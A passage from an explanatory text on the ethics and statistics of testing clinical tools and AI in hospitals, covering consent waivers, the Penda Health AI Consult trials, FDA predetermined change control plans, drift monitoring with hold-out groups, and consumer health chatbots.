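Asking each patient for consent is slow, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. Under the Common Rule, a committee can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. Fear that patients would refuse does not justify a waiver.

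A hospital that is allowed to test a change is not automatically allowed to reuse the data. US privacy law lets a hospital use its records to treat patients and improve its own services. To use them for research, the hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver, unless the data has no identifying details. A vendor therefore cannot assume it may train a commercial model on records the hospital used to compare two alerts.

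Researchers need rules for stopping a trial early. In a medical trial, an independent committee usually examines the results at planned intervals, and each additional check raises the risk of a false positive. If a tool makes no difference and the committee checks five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one check wrongly finds a difference is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall chance near 5%. Many committees would stop a trial for signs of harm on weaker evidence than they would require for a benefit.

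### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. For one group, each positive post by a friend had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden at a given viewing. Facebook hid negative posts from another group in the same way. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 they wrote.

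Although the effect was tiny, the results provoked a big reaction when researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published them in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had consented only through the terms of service and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell's review board had decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

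In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), acknowledged that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook as a private company. But he was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

KevinMD (2014) published an argument that this scrutiny creates odd incentives. People criticize companies for publishing an experiment, but much less for running similar ones to make money and keeping the results private. This is a fair criticism of how people judge companies, but it is a better reason to review the private experiments than to excuse the published one. The same objection would apply more strongly to a hospital that relied on a form signed at admission, because a sick patient can't easily go elsewhere.

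### Quick tests at NYU Langone

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has chosen low-risk changes for its A/B tests. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019) report in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* that the group completed ten randomised projects in a year with a team that cost less than $350,000.

| What the hospital tested | Size of test | Result |
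|---|---|---|
| New wordings of an alert about helping smokers quit | 15,353 office visits | The wording that mentioned billing worked best |
| Letters about overdue preventive care, or no letter | 3,457 patients | No difference in care received |
| Phone calls after patients left hospital, or no call | 3,267 patients | No difference in later acute care or patient ratings |
| Community health workers for high-risk emergency patients, or none | 2,314 patients | No difference in later acute care |

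The hospital had made about 19,000 of those phone calls in the previous year without knowing whether they helped. A finding of "no difference" does not prove that they had no effect. If 12% of patients normally return to hospital within a month, a test with 3,267 patients would fail to detect a drop to 10% more often than not. The result is still a good reason to doubt that the calls were worth their cost.

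NYU Langone's review board classified the projects as quality improvement. The hospital's own staff ran them to improve local care, the risk was minimal, and the aim was to increase the use of practices that doctors already recommended. The hospital did not ask for consent or let patients opt out. It preferred to test services that were already scarce, to avoid taking a possibly useful service away from anyone. For example, it did not have enough staff to call every patient, so it used record numbers to choose who got a call.

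In one early test, the hospital assigned two versions of a flu vaccination alert by patient, so nearly every nurse saw both versions while caring for different people. To avoid this problem, which Raji and Liu warned about, the hospital assigned versions by medical practice in its next alert test. The flu test also showed that the alert was appearing in operating rooms, where staff wouldn't give vaccines. According to *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, later fixes cut the alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day without reducing vaccination orders.

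NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* now lists 47 completed trials. In one, a shorter mammogram reminder with a booking link raised the appointment rate from 35% to 50%. In another, showing clinicians a predictive model's risk scores for patients with COVID-19 was safe but did not shorten hospital stays.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool that can affect treatment more directly. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients. As they type their notes, AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

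Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without advice from an AI tool. Penda had first audited 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool and found none unsafe. It then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it for the rest without showing them its output. Afterwards, 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

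| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

These reductions are large enough to matter, but the doctors judged written notes instead of watching the visits. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

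Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of this group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones.

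The ethics committee required no new consent because Penda was introducing the tool in stages anyway and the study used only routine data without identifying details. The researchers included only patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers research. This excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits.

During the study, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult, running silently, had raised red warnings that the clinician could not see. In the group where clinicians had access to the tool, an infant died after the tool had recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw that warning. The study compared the two groups because nobody knew whether the tool did more good than harm. Still, a hospital that runs a tool silently should decide in advance whether someone will watch for the most serious warnings and step in, even if that weakens the comparison.

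A formal trial followed from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time the researchers asked for written consent, and only 3% of eligible patients declined. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The researchers set no rules for stopping early if the tool succeeded, because it only advised clinicians.

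The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the tool helped patients, but a modest benefit remains possible.

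The researchers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, using the earlier formula and their allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. For rarer outcomes such as hospitalisation and death, they cite an estimate of more than 100,000.

Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Anyone running a quick test that measured only these ratings would have called the tool a success. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Her account makes it plausible that the tool helps some patients, but it cannot show how common such cases are.

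### Shifting patients towards the better option

In an ordinary trial, about half the patients get the worse option until the trial ends. An adaptive trial changes as results arrive, for example by dropping a version that is failing or assigning more new patients to the better-performing one. Horwitz and colleagues hope to use such designs at NYU Langone.

William Thompson, a researcher at Yale University, proposed a way to do this in 1933, with medical treatments in mind:

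1. Use the results so far to calculate the probability that each treatment is the best.
2. Assign the next patient to each treatment with that probability.
3. Add the patient's outcome to the results and repeat.

Suppose 14 of 20 patients have recovered with treatment A and 10 of 20 with treatment B. If the researchers began with no view about either recovery rate, there is now about a 90% chance that A is better, so the next patient has that chance of getting A. If B then does well, later patients become more likely to get B. Websites routinely use this method to choose headlines and advertisements, where clicks arrive within seconds.

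The drawback is that the groups become unequal, which makes the comparison less precise. Suppose the true recovery rates are 70% with A and 50% with B, and a trial of 200 patients gives A to 180 of them. About 16 more patients recover than if the trial had split them equally, but the comparison is only about as precise as in an equally split trial of 67 patients.

In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood, in newborn babies whose lungs were failing. They assigned each baby's treatment as if drawing a ball from an urn that began with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. Each survival added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added one for the other.

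The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got standard care and died, so the urn then held three ECMO balls and one for standard care. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived. The method had protected these babies from what now looks like the worse treatment, but only one baby had received standard care, so a 95% confidence interval for the death rate under standard care runs from 2.5% to 100%. The comparison is even weaker if that baby was sicker than the others.

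Many doctors remained unconvinced, and researchers ran further trials. In the largest, a British trial published in 1996, 59% of the babies assigned to standard care died, compared with 32% of those assigned to ECMO. ECMO did save lives, but many more babies in a control group died before the question was settled. A more balanced first trial might have settled it sooner.

Researchers can reduce this problem by splitting patients equally at first and never letting either group's share fall below, say, 30%. Adaptive assignment also needs quick outcomes. If recovery takes a year to measure, most patients will have joined the trial before the first results can guide treatment. Adaptive assignment can also mislead when the mix of patients changes over time. If most patients are getting A by winter, when sicker people arrive, A will look worse than it is unless the researchers compare patients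 who joined at about the same time.

### Whether it is safer not to test

Hospitals often introduce a new alert or letter for everyone without testing it. This is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that health systems often have an ethical obligation to run experiments, because they control who gets what and need to know the effects of their own policies.

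The public may object to experiments in ordinary care. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked 5,873 people in 16 studies about imagined policies. In one example, a hospital wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps on either a badge or a poster. People often approved of giving everyone one version or the other, but disapproved of assigning patients at random to find out which worked better.

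Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) challenged this result in *Experimentation Aversion*. Someone who dislikes the badge has a sensible reason to dislike any experiment that includes it, even if the badge is popular on average. To judge aversion fairly, we should therefore compare the experiment with whichever policy each person likes less. When they made this comparison, the aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested.

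Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. Some people objected to the experiment despite approving of both policies. So the aversion probably exists, but the original averages were weak evidence of how common it is. All of these people judged imagined cases, and patients in a real hospital might react differently.

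Patients' vulnerability and the need to keep their trust are better reasons for caution than a dislike of randomness. Patients are often frightened, in pain or unconscious, and they depend on the people running the test. From 1932 to 1972, US government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease, and deceived them about it. Modern consent rules are partly a response to that study. Patients who suspect that a hospital is secretly experimenting on them may avoid care or hide information, and a test comparing two alerts would not measure that harm.

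The argument that not testing is also an experiment holds only if the hospital would otherwise have made the change for everyone. A test then exposes fewer people to an unproven change, but it creates a new risk if the hospital would otherwise have done nothing. Managers have a reason to call a risky change "quality improvement" if the label lets them skip consent, so someone independent should check the label. *Learning health system strategies in the AI era* describes a group at UC San Diego that includes ethics board members and coordinates both quality improvement and research projects.

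Openness would probably help patients trust these experiments. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising Meyer's talk, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. Few patients refused in the Penda trial, which is encouraging, although patients may agree more readily to a tool that advises their clinician than to one that replaces part of their care.

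### Which changes hospitals can test quickly

Horwitz and colleagues look for changes that affect many patients and have short-term outcomes that the hospital already records. They say anyone testing whether a treatment is safe or effective should run a clinical trial instead.

| Change | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Wording or timing of appointment reminders | Quick A/B test, usually without individual consent |
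| Layout of an alert about a recommended vaccine | Quick A/B test that assigns whole clinics or wards |
| A language model that advises clinicians on treatment | Ethics review and a randomised trial, with consent unless the committee waives it |
| A higher threshold for a sepsis alert | Test on past data first, then ethics review and close safety monitoring |
| Software that prescribes or clears scans without a clinician | Full clinical trial, normally with consent |
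| Withholding care that already has good evidence | None, because there is no real uncertainty |

Whether a quick test is appropriate depends on what each version could lead staff to do. If one wording of a sepsis alert leads nurses to wait an hour longer to act than another does, patients could die, even though the two wordings might seem as harmless as two reminder letters. A hospital should use a quick test for such an alert only if both wordings call for the same prompt action and someone checks for delays as the results arrive.

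## Updating and monitoring a clinical tool after release

A clinical tool that passed its tests can become less accurate as patients, treatments and equipment change. Its maker can lock the model, so that it gives the same output for the same input until the maker issues a new version. The maker can instead schedule updates, retraining the model from time to time and testing each version before releasing it. Or it can allow continuous learning, in which the model adjusts itself as new cases arrive, before anyone tests the result.

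### Why most clinical models stay locked

Continuous learning leaves very little evidence about any one version. Suppose a tool scores 50 patients a day and retrains itself every night. If one day's version makes no mistakes, the rule of three shows only that its error rate is below about 6%, and by then the hospital is using a different version. If the predictions also affect treatment, each retraining repeats the error of naive updating.

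The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time, expects it to remain largely unchanged, and generally requires another application for later changes.

China's regulator is stricter and does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to Liu and Yu (2026) in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If the maker changes the algorithm itself, it normally has to apply for a new review. If it only retrains the model on new data, it has to apply when performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version.

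Under this rule, a maker that tests on more cases is more likely to need a new review, even for an improvement. If retraining raised a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 92%, a test with 300 cancers would usually find no statistically significant difference, but one with 10,000 almost certainly would.

In *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) found no explicit provision in European Union device law for approving or monitoring devices that learn by themselves. Any significant change to the algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a device meets the rules. They warn that this may lead makers to freeze their models.

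A revised EU liability law expands makers' duty to provide updates, according to *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The law also lets courts presume that a product was defective if the maker cannot show that it kept proper records and monitored the product. A maker could therefore be sued for not updating a model, even though updating it could require a new assessment.

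Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) report in *Who moved my scan?* that makers in the United States often lock their models to avoid another FDA review. They add that makers almost always avoid retraining after release because of the cost of reassessment. One of their examples is ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays and received EU certification in 2022, but may report on its own only for healthy patients. They argue that regulators would have learned more by letting it handle every scan under supervision. That is probably true, because a radiologist's reading would then provide a label for each scan. But radiologists would also have to read the normal scans, which is the work ChestLink was meant to save them.

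Locking a model does not prevent drift. If a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients, and better care later lowers their risk to 12%, the locked model will still predict 20%. Lee and colleagues cite models of acute kidney injury whose calibration drifted in this way without any retraining.

### Approving changes in advance

The United States has a compromise between locking a model and reviewing every update. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and its current guidance dates from August 2025.

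The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier edition of that guidance, divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of each change, including whether it will apply to every hospital or only some
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

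The maker sets the pass marks in advance and tests the new version on data its developers have not used. It compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original helps prevent the slow decline that 510(k) comparisons can miss. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. It can repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, which gives a maker eager to release the update a reason to look for such a cause.

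The FDA does not rule out continuous learning. It will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and it suggests that makers set firm limits on what those updates can change.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves likely problems up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to improve its sensitivity, and also extend its use to new X-ray machines. The FDA gives no numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 85%. The retrained version must do significantly better than 85%, and sensitivity on a new machine must be within five percentage points of that on the old ones.

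1. The maker collects X-rays from the old machines and the new one. Radiologists record where each tube is, and the maker seals some of the X-rays for testing.
2. It retrains the model on the rest.
3. On the sealed X-rays from the old machines, the new version finds 540 of 600 misplaced tubes, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval is 88% to 92%, so the new version passes.
4. On those from the new machine, it finds 534 of 600, or 89%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.5 points worse to 2.5 points better, so it passes this test too.
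5. The maker checks that false alarms are still within the plan's limit. It then updates the instructions, tells hospitals about the change, releases the new version and monitors it.

Adding one X-ray machine can require a large study. If the maker had only 150 X-rays of misplaced tubes from the new machine and the software found 134 of them, its sensitivity would again be 89%, but the confidence interval would extend to six points worse, so the update would fail. If one tube in 40 is misplaced, the maker needs about 24,000 X-rays from the new machine to get 600 that show a misplaced tube.

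The plan covers only the changes it lists. If the maker used the same X-rays to train the model to detect a collapsed lung, the FDA would require a new application, even if the model did this just as accurately. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker carries out a listed change but has to apply again because it established the true answers by a different method from the one in the plan.

Software that checks feeding tube placement is an easy case for retraining, because a radiologist reads every X-ray and the software does not affect where the tube is. A retraining plan for a sepsis alert would still face the problem of naive updating, because approving the method in advance does not fix unreliable labels.

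*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a survey by Patryk Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of these plans, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an assessment of the effects.

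Dabek and colleagues call the low number a missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. The number may be low partly because the FDA authorised the first plan in 2023 and finalised its guidance more than a year later. Many makers may also not intend to retrain their models. Among plans that specified how the maker would notify users, 70% included changes to the label or instructions, but only 33% included a notice in the software. Some doctors may therefore not realise that a tool has changed.

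Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies could do so.

### What to monitor

Hospitals need to monitor locked models as well as changing ones. For a sepsis alert, a monitoring plan might look like this:

| What to track | Example | When the hospital knows | Who reviews it |
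|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, share with no blood count | Same day | Technical staff |
| Outputs | Share of patients who trigger an alert | Same day | Technical staff and ward managers |
| Staff response | Share of alerts that nurses answer, time to antibiotics | Same day | Ward managers |
| Outcomes | Missed cases and false alarms, by patient group | Weeks later | Clinicians independent of the vendor |

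To count missed cases, clinicians have to check a random sample of patients who triggered no alert, which is the most expensive part of the plan.

The inputs to a sepsis alert are much easier to track than its accuracy. If the laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the average value will change suddenly, and technical staff can correct the problem before anyone knows which patients had sepsis. But a change in inputs does not always make the alert less accurate. For example, a ward may start admitting older patients for whom the alert works just as well.

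*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. (Visar Berisha, who compared consumer and clinical AI in *Scientific American*, is a co-author.) When the data have changed, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen. If it has, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects more labels for them, which the developer can use to recalibrate the model.

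A hospital should check the tool's performance against some patient outcomes at regular intervals, even if the inputs have not changed. If doctors adopt a new treatment, the same kinds of patient may arrive with the same test results but have different outcomes. Only outcome data would show this change.

### Detecting a real decline

The performance test of Dolin and colleagues starts from a tolerated fall, which the hospital sets according to what would matter to patients. The alarm goes off only if there is good evidence that:

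earlier performance − current performance > tolerated fall

Suppose an alert caught 80% of 1,000 sepsis cases before release, and the hospital tolerates a fall of five percentage points. In the next three months, the alert catches 140 of 200 cases, or 70%. The fall is ten points, but chance typically shifts the difference by about 3.5 points, so this is not strong evidence that the true fall is more than five. If the alert catches 140 of another 200 cases in the following three months, the typical chance variation drops to 2.6 points, and the evidence that the true fall is more than five points becomes significant at the 5% level. By then, the alert has missed about 40 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity.

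A vendor pooling results from 20 such hospitals would have 400 cases in about nine days. It would find a general decline much sooner, but the average could hide a failure at one hospital.

A running total can give a single hospital an earlier warning. Dolin and colleagues cite researchers who used this method, called a CUSUM chart, to track the inputs of medical AI. A hospital could also use it for missed cases by updating the total each month:

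new total = previous total + share of cases missed − 22.5%

If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. The total will usually stay low if the alert misses the expected 20% of cases. If the alert starts missing 30%, the total rises by 7.5 points a month and passes a limit of 12 in the second month. With about 67 cases a month, chance alone would push the total past this limit roughly once in five years. The hospital could use the running total to decide when to investigate, and the stricter test to decide whether the fall is larger than it tolerates.

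The more measures a hospital tracks, the more false alarms it gets. If it tests 40 measures every week at the 5% level, it will get about two false alarms a week even when nothing has changed, and staff will soon ignore the alarms. Testing each measure at the 0.125% level would cut this to two or three a year but would make real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false and stay valid no matter how often staff check the results.

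### Deciding who can switch a tool off

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) quotes advice from Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, a US nonprofit that collects reports of medical device problems. He said that before introducing a tool, hospitals should decide who has the authority to intervene. The article lists three decisions to assign: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

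It makes sense to give different people the power to override, suspend and restart the tool. Any doctor or nurse should be able to override it for a patient. A senior clinician on duty should be able to suspend it for a whole ward without waiting for a committee. People who did not build, sell or champion the tool should decide when it is safe to restart. The hospital also needs to plan how staff will work while the tool is off, since nurses who have relied on an alert for years may be out of practice at looking for sepsis themselves.

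If a clinical tool performs worse after an update, the maker may be able to restore the previous version, and the FDA asks makers to consider setting criteria for doing so. Restoring it helps only if the update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the old version may be no better.

### When lower accuracy is good news

A tool's measured accuracy can fall because the tool is helping patients, as with the heart attack model discussed earlier. SPARRA, a model used in Scotland, predicts each patient's risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year. General practitioners can see the scores, which are updated monthly, and may follow up high-risk patients more closely.

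Suppose SPARRA gives each of 10,000 patients a 30% risk of admission, and extra care lowers their admission rate to 24%. The model now seems to predict 600 too many admissions, but lowering the scores to 24% would be naive updating.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses a remedy, which is to keep a hold-out group of patients whose scores doctors do not see. Doctors can still offer these patients the same care as anyone else. If 30% of similar patients in this group have an emergency admission, the model is still accurate and the scores are helping GPs to prevent admissions. If only 24% do, the model is out of date and the scores are making no difference. The developer can also retrain the model on the hold-out group alone, since the scores did not affect those patients' treatment.

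### How large a hold-out group should be

Chislett and colleagues do not specify how large the group should be. A larger group leaves more patients without a useful score, but a smaller one gives the developer less data, so the retrained model makes more mistakes for everyone else.

Let N be the number of patients, n the number in the hold-out group, and b the benefit each of them loses. Suppose the errors of the retrained model cause each of the other patients an average harm of c/n, so that doubling the group halves this harm. Then:

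total harm = n × b + (N − n) × c / n

The total is lowest when n = √(N × c / b). If there are 100,000 patients (N), the scores prevent one admission for every 50 patients (b = 0.02), and c is 2, the best size (n) is about 3,200.

| Patients in the hold-out group | Admissions the scores would have prevented | Admissions caused by the retrained model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 198 | 218 |
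| 3,200 | 64 | 61 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 18 | 218 |

The values of b and c are invented, and a developer would have to estimate them from earlier versions of the model. Whatever their values, the square root means that the best hold-out group is a larger share of a smaller population. In this example, with only 1,000 patients, the best size would be 316, or nearly a third of them. Hold-out groups therefore suit a national tool such as SPARRA much better than a model that one hospital uses.

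The group has to last long enough for the outcomes to appear, which takes at least a year for SPARRA. After that, the developer can keep the same patients or draw new ones. Keeping them puts the whole burden on a few people. If the developer instead drew a new 3.2% of patients each year, about 28% would spend at least one year in the group over a decade, but few would spend more than one or two. But some new members would still be benefiting from care prompted by earlier scores, so the tool would still partly influence their outcomes.

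### When withholding a score is acceptable

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the group. Choosing patients at random gives the most representative data, but only if nobody asks for their consent. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random gives patients treated in the same place the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices best, but a model retrained on volunteers may work badly for people who rarely volunteer.

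A hold-out group is also harder to justify than a randomised trial, because it usually lacks equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which group will do better. A hospital has no reason to use a score unless it helps patients, and if the hospital already knows that it does, it knows that the hold-out group is losing that benefit. The justification has to be that withholding the score from a few patients keeps it accurate for everyone else.

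For SPARRA, Chislett and colleagues consider this argument reasonable because an emergency admission within a year is not an immediate danger, the score is only a small part of a GP's decision, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they say that a hold-out group would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are already very ill and a missed warning could kill them.

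The conclusion about the sepsis model assumes that its alerts help, but the evidence for this is weak, especially for the first version. A hospital that does not know whether its alerts save lives could still justify a randomised trial. If the trial showed a benefit, it would be wrong to keep withholding alerts just to collect clean data.

Chislett and colleagues also recognise that the more dangerous it is to withhold a score, the more dangerous it usually is to rely on an inaccurate one. Hold-out groups are therefore least acceptable for some of the tools that most need clean data. Developers could instead try to correct for the effect of treatment, but they would need records of every action doctors took in response to a score, and few health systems keep these.

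### How well monitoring works now

Most AI devices seem to have no systematic monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Raz and colleagues report that hospitals often have to devise their own checks, with doctors finding out for themselves where a tool works well and where it raises too many alerts. Lee and colleagues warn that monitoring will probably work best at well-resourced hospitals. This is a serious weakness in the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards.

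Reports of harm are not enough to monitor a tool after release. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, only about 5% of AI devices have had any adverse-event reports. This could mean that the devices are very safe or that doctors rarely recognise the software's part in a mistake. If a tool contributed to 100 missed diagnoses a year, and doctors traced one in ten to the software and reported one in ten of those, the FDA would receive one report. Some wrong diagnoses also do not meet the criteria for an adverse event, and the FDA's guidance on change control plans asks makers how they will track these.

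Recall figures are a poor measure of drift, the gradual loss of a model's accuracy. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices in which 5.8% were eventually recalled, mostly for software defects, but a model can drift without any defect in its code.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has warned that no US health system is "currently capable of validating an AI algorithm once it's in use" (quoted in Handler, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails*). Taken literally, this is too strong, because Wong and colleagues evaluated the second Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems that were using it. But that was a research project, and its results came years after hospitals began to rely on the alerts, so Califf's claim is more plausible as a description of routine monitoring.

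The JAMA meeting report that Handler describes recommends a shared data network modelled on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety. Researchers could use the network to compare a tool's performance across many hospitals and might notice when the tool starts to fail at one of them.

The FDA has taken a first step in this direction. On 18 November 2026, Schabacker said the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build it, but he gave no timetable or budget and named no participants. He also said ECRI had extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and had begun to receive reports. The network can reveal only problems that someone notices and reports. Measuring performance across hospitals could also reveal the others, so the contract may prove more valuable than the network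 if enough hospitals take part.

### Separate rules for academic hospitals

Some hospitals build and use their own models. Scott Gottlieb, another former FDA commissioner, argued in 2026 that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his view that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

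There is a good case for treating a hospital's own model differently from a commercial one. A hospital can test its model on its own patients, ask the staff who use it what goes wrong, and switch it off the same day. If it had to submit a full device application for each update, it might leave an outdated model in place. A commercial vendor has to show that its product works at hundreds of hospitals it does not run.

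But a hospital that builds a model may judge it too kindly. It also has data on fewer patients than a national vendor, so it would take longer to detect a decline in performance or a rare harm. If another hospital copied the model, the original tests would be weak evidence that it worked there. And if Califf is even roughly right, many academic hospitals cannot yet do the monitoring that would justify lighter rules. Before a hospital qualifies for the separate rules, Congress could require it to show that it can measure missed cases, have outsiders review the results and suspend a model quickly.

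## Judging consumer chatbots that give medical advice

Unlike a hospital that builds its own model, a company that runs a consumer chatbot usually can't look up what happened to the people who used it. The chatbot's advice also reaches far more people. Companies release and update these chatbots like other consumer software, but many people use them as they would a doctor or nurse.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Over 5% of ChatGPT's messages are about health care, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can understand users' medical data*. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, cite a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of people had used AI for health advice. They also cite a West Health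 and Gallup survey in which 14% said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a health professional in the previous 30 days. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but the survey can't show how many.

### What OpenAI offers and promises

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. A small group of users tried it first, and more than 70% of their health conversations still took place in ordinary chats. So when OpenAI began opening the feature to adults across the United States in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT can, for example, compare a new blood test with earlier ones. OpenAI says the feature supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis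 or treatment".

OpenAI narrowed its promise about data between the two launches. In January, the company said it would not train its foundation models, the general models behind ChatGPT, on any conversation in the Health space. ChatGPT would also suggest moving health questions there. In July, OpenAI promised not to use connected records, or conversations that use them, for training or for targeting ads. Other health conversations, including those where someone just types in their symptoms, follow the user's ordinary training setting.

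HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, protects data held by certain organisations, such as healthcare providers and insurers, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). When a patient copies a hospital record into ChatGPT, the copy is mostly subject to OpenAI's own rules rather than HIPAA.

### Intended use and the law

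US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A disclaimer does not settle what the maker intends. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA may also intervene because of how a company markets a product or what the product does, for example if it refers to diseases or supports urgent decisions.

Suppose a parent describes a child's fever, stiff neck and rash to two programs, and both reply that the child may have meningitis and should go to hospital now. One company sells its program as a way to check children for meningitis, so it is a medical device and the company needs evidence to satisfy the FDA. The other company sells a general assistant for writing, coding and conversation, and may not have to show the FDA anything. Yet a wrong answer from either program would put the child at the same risk.

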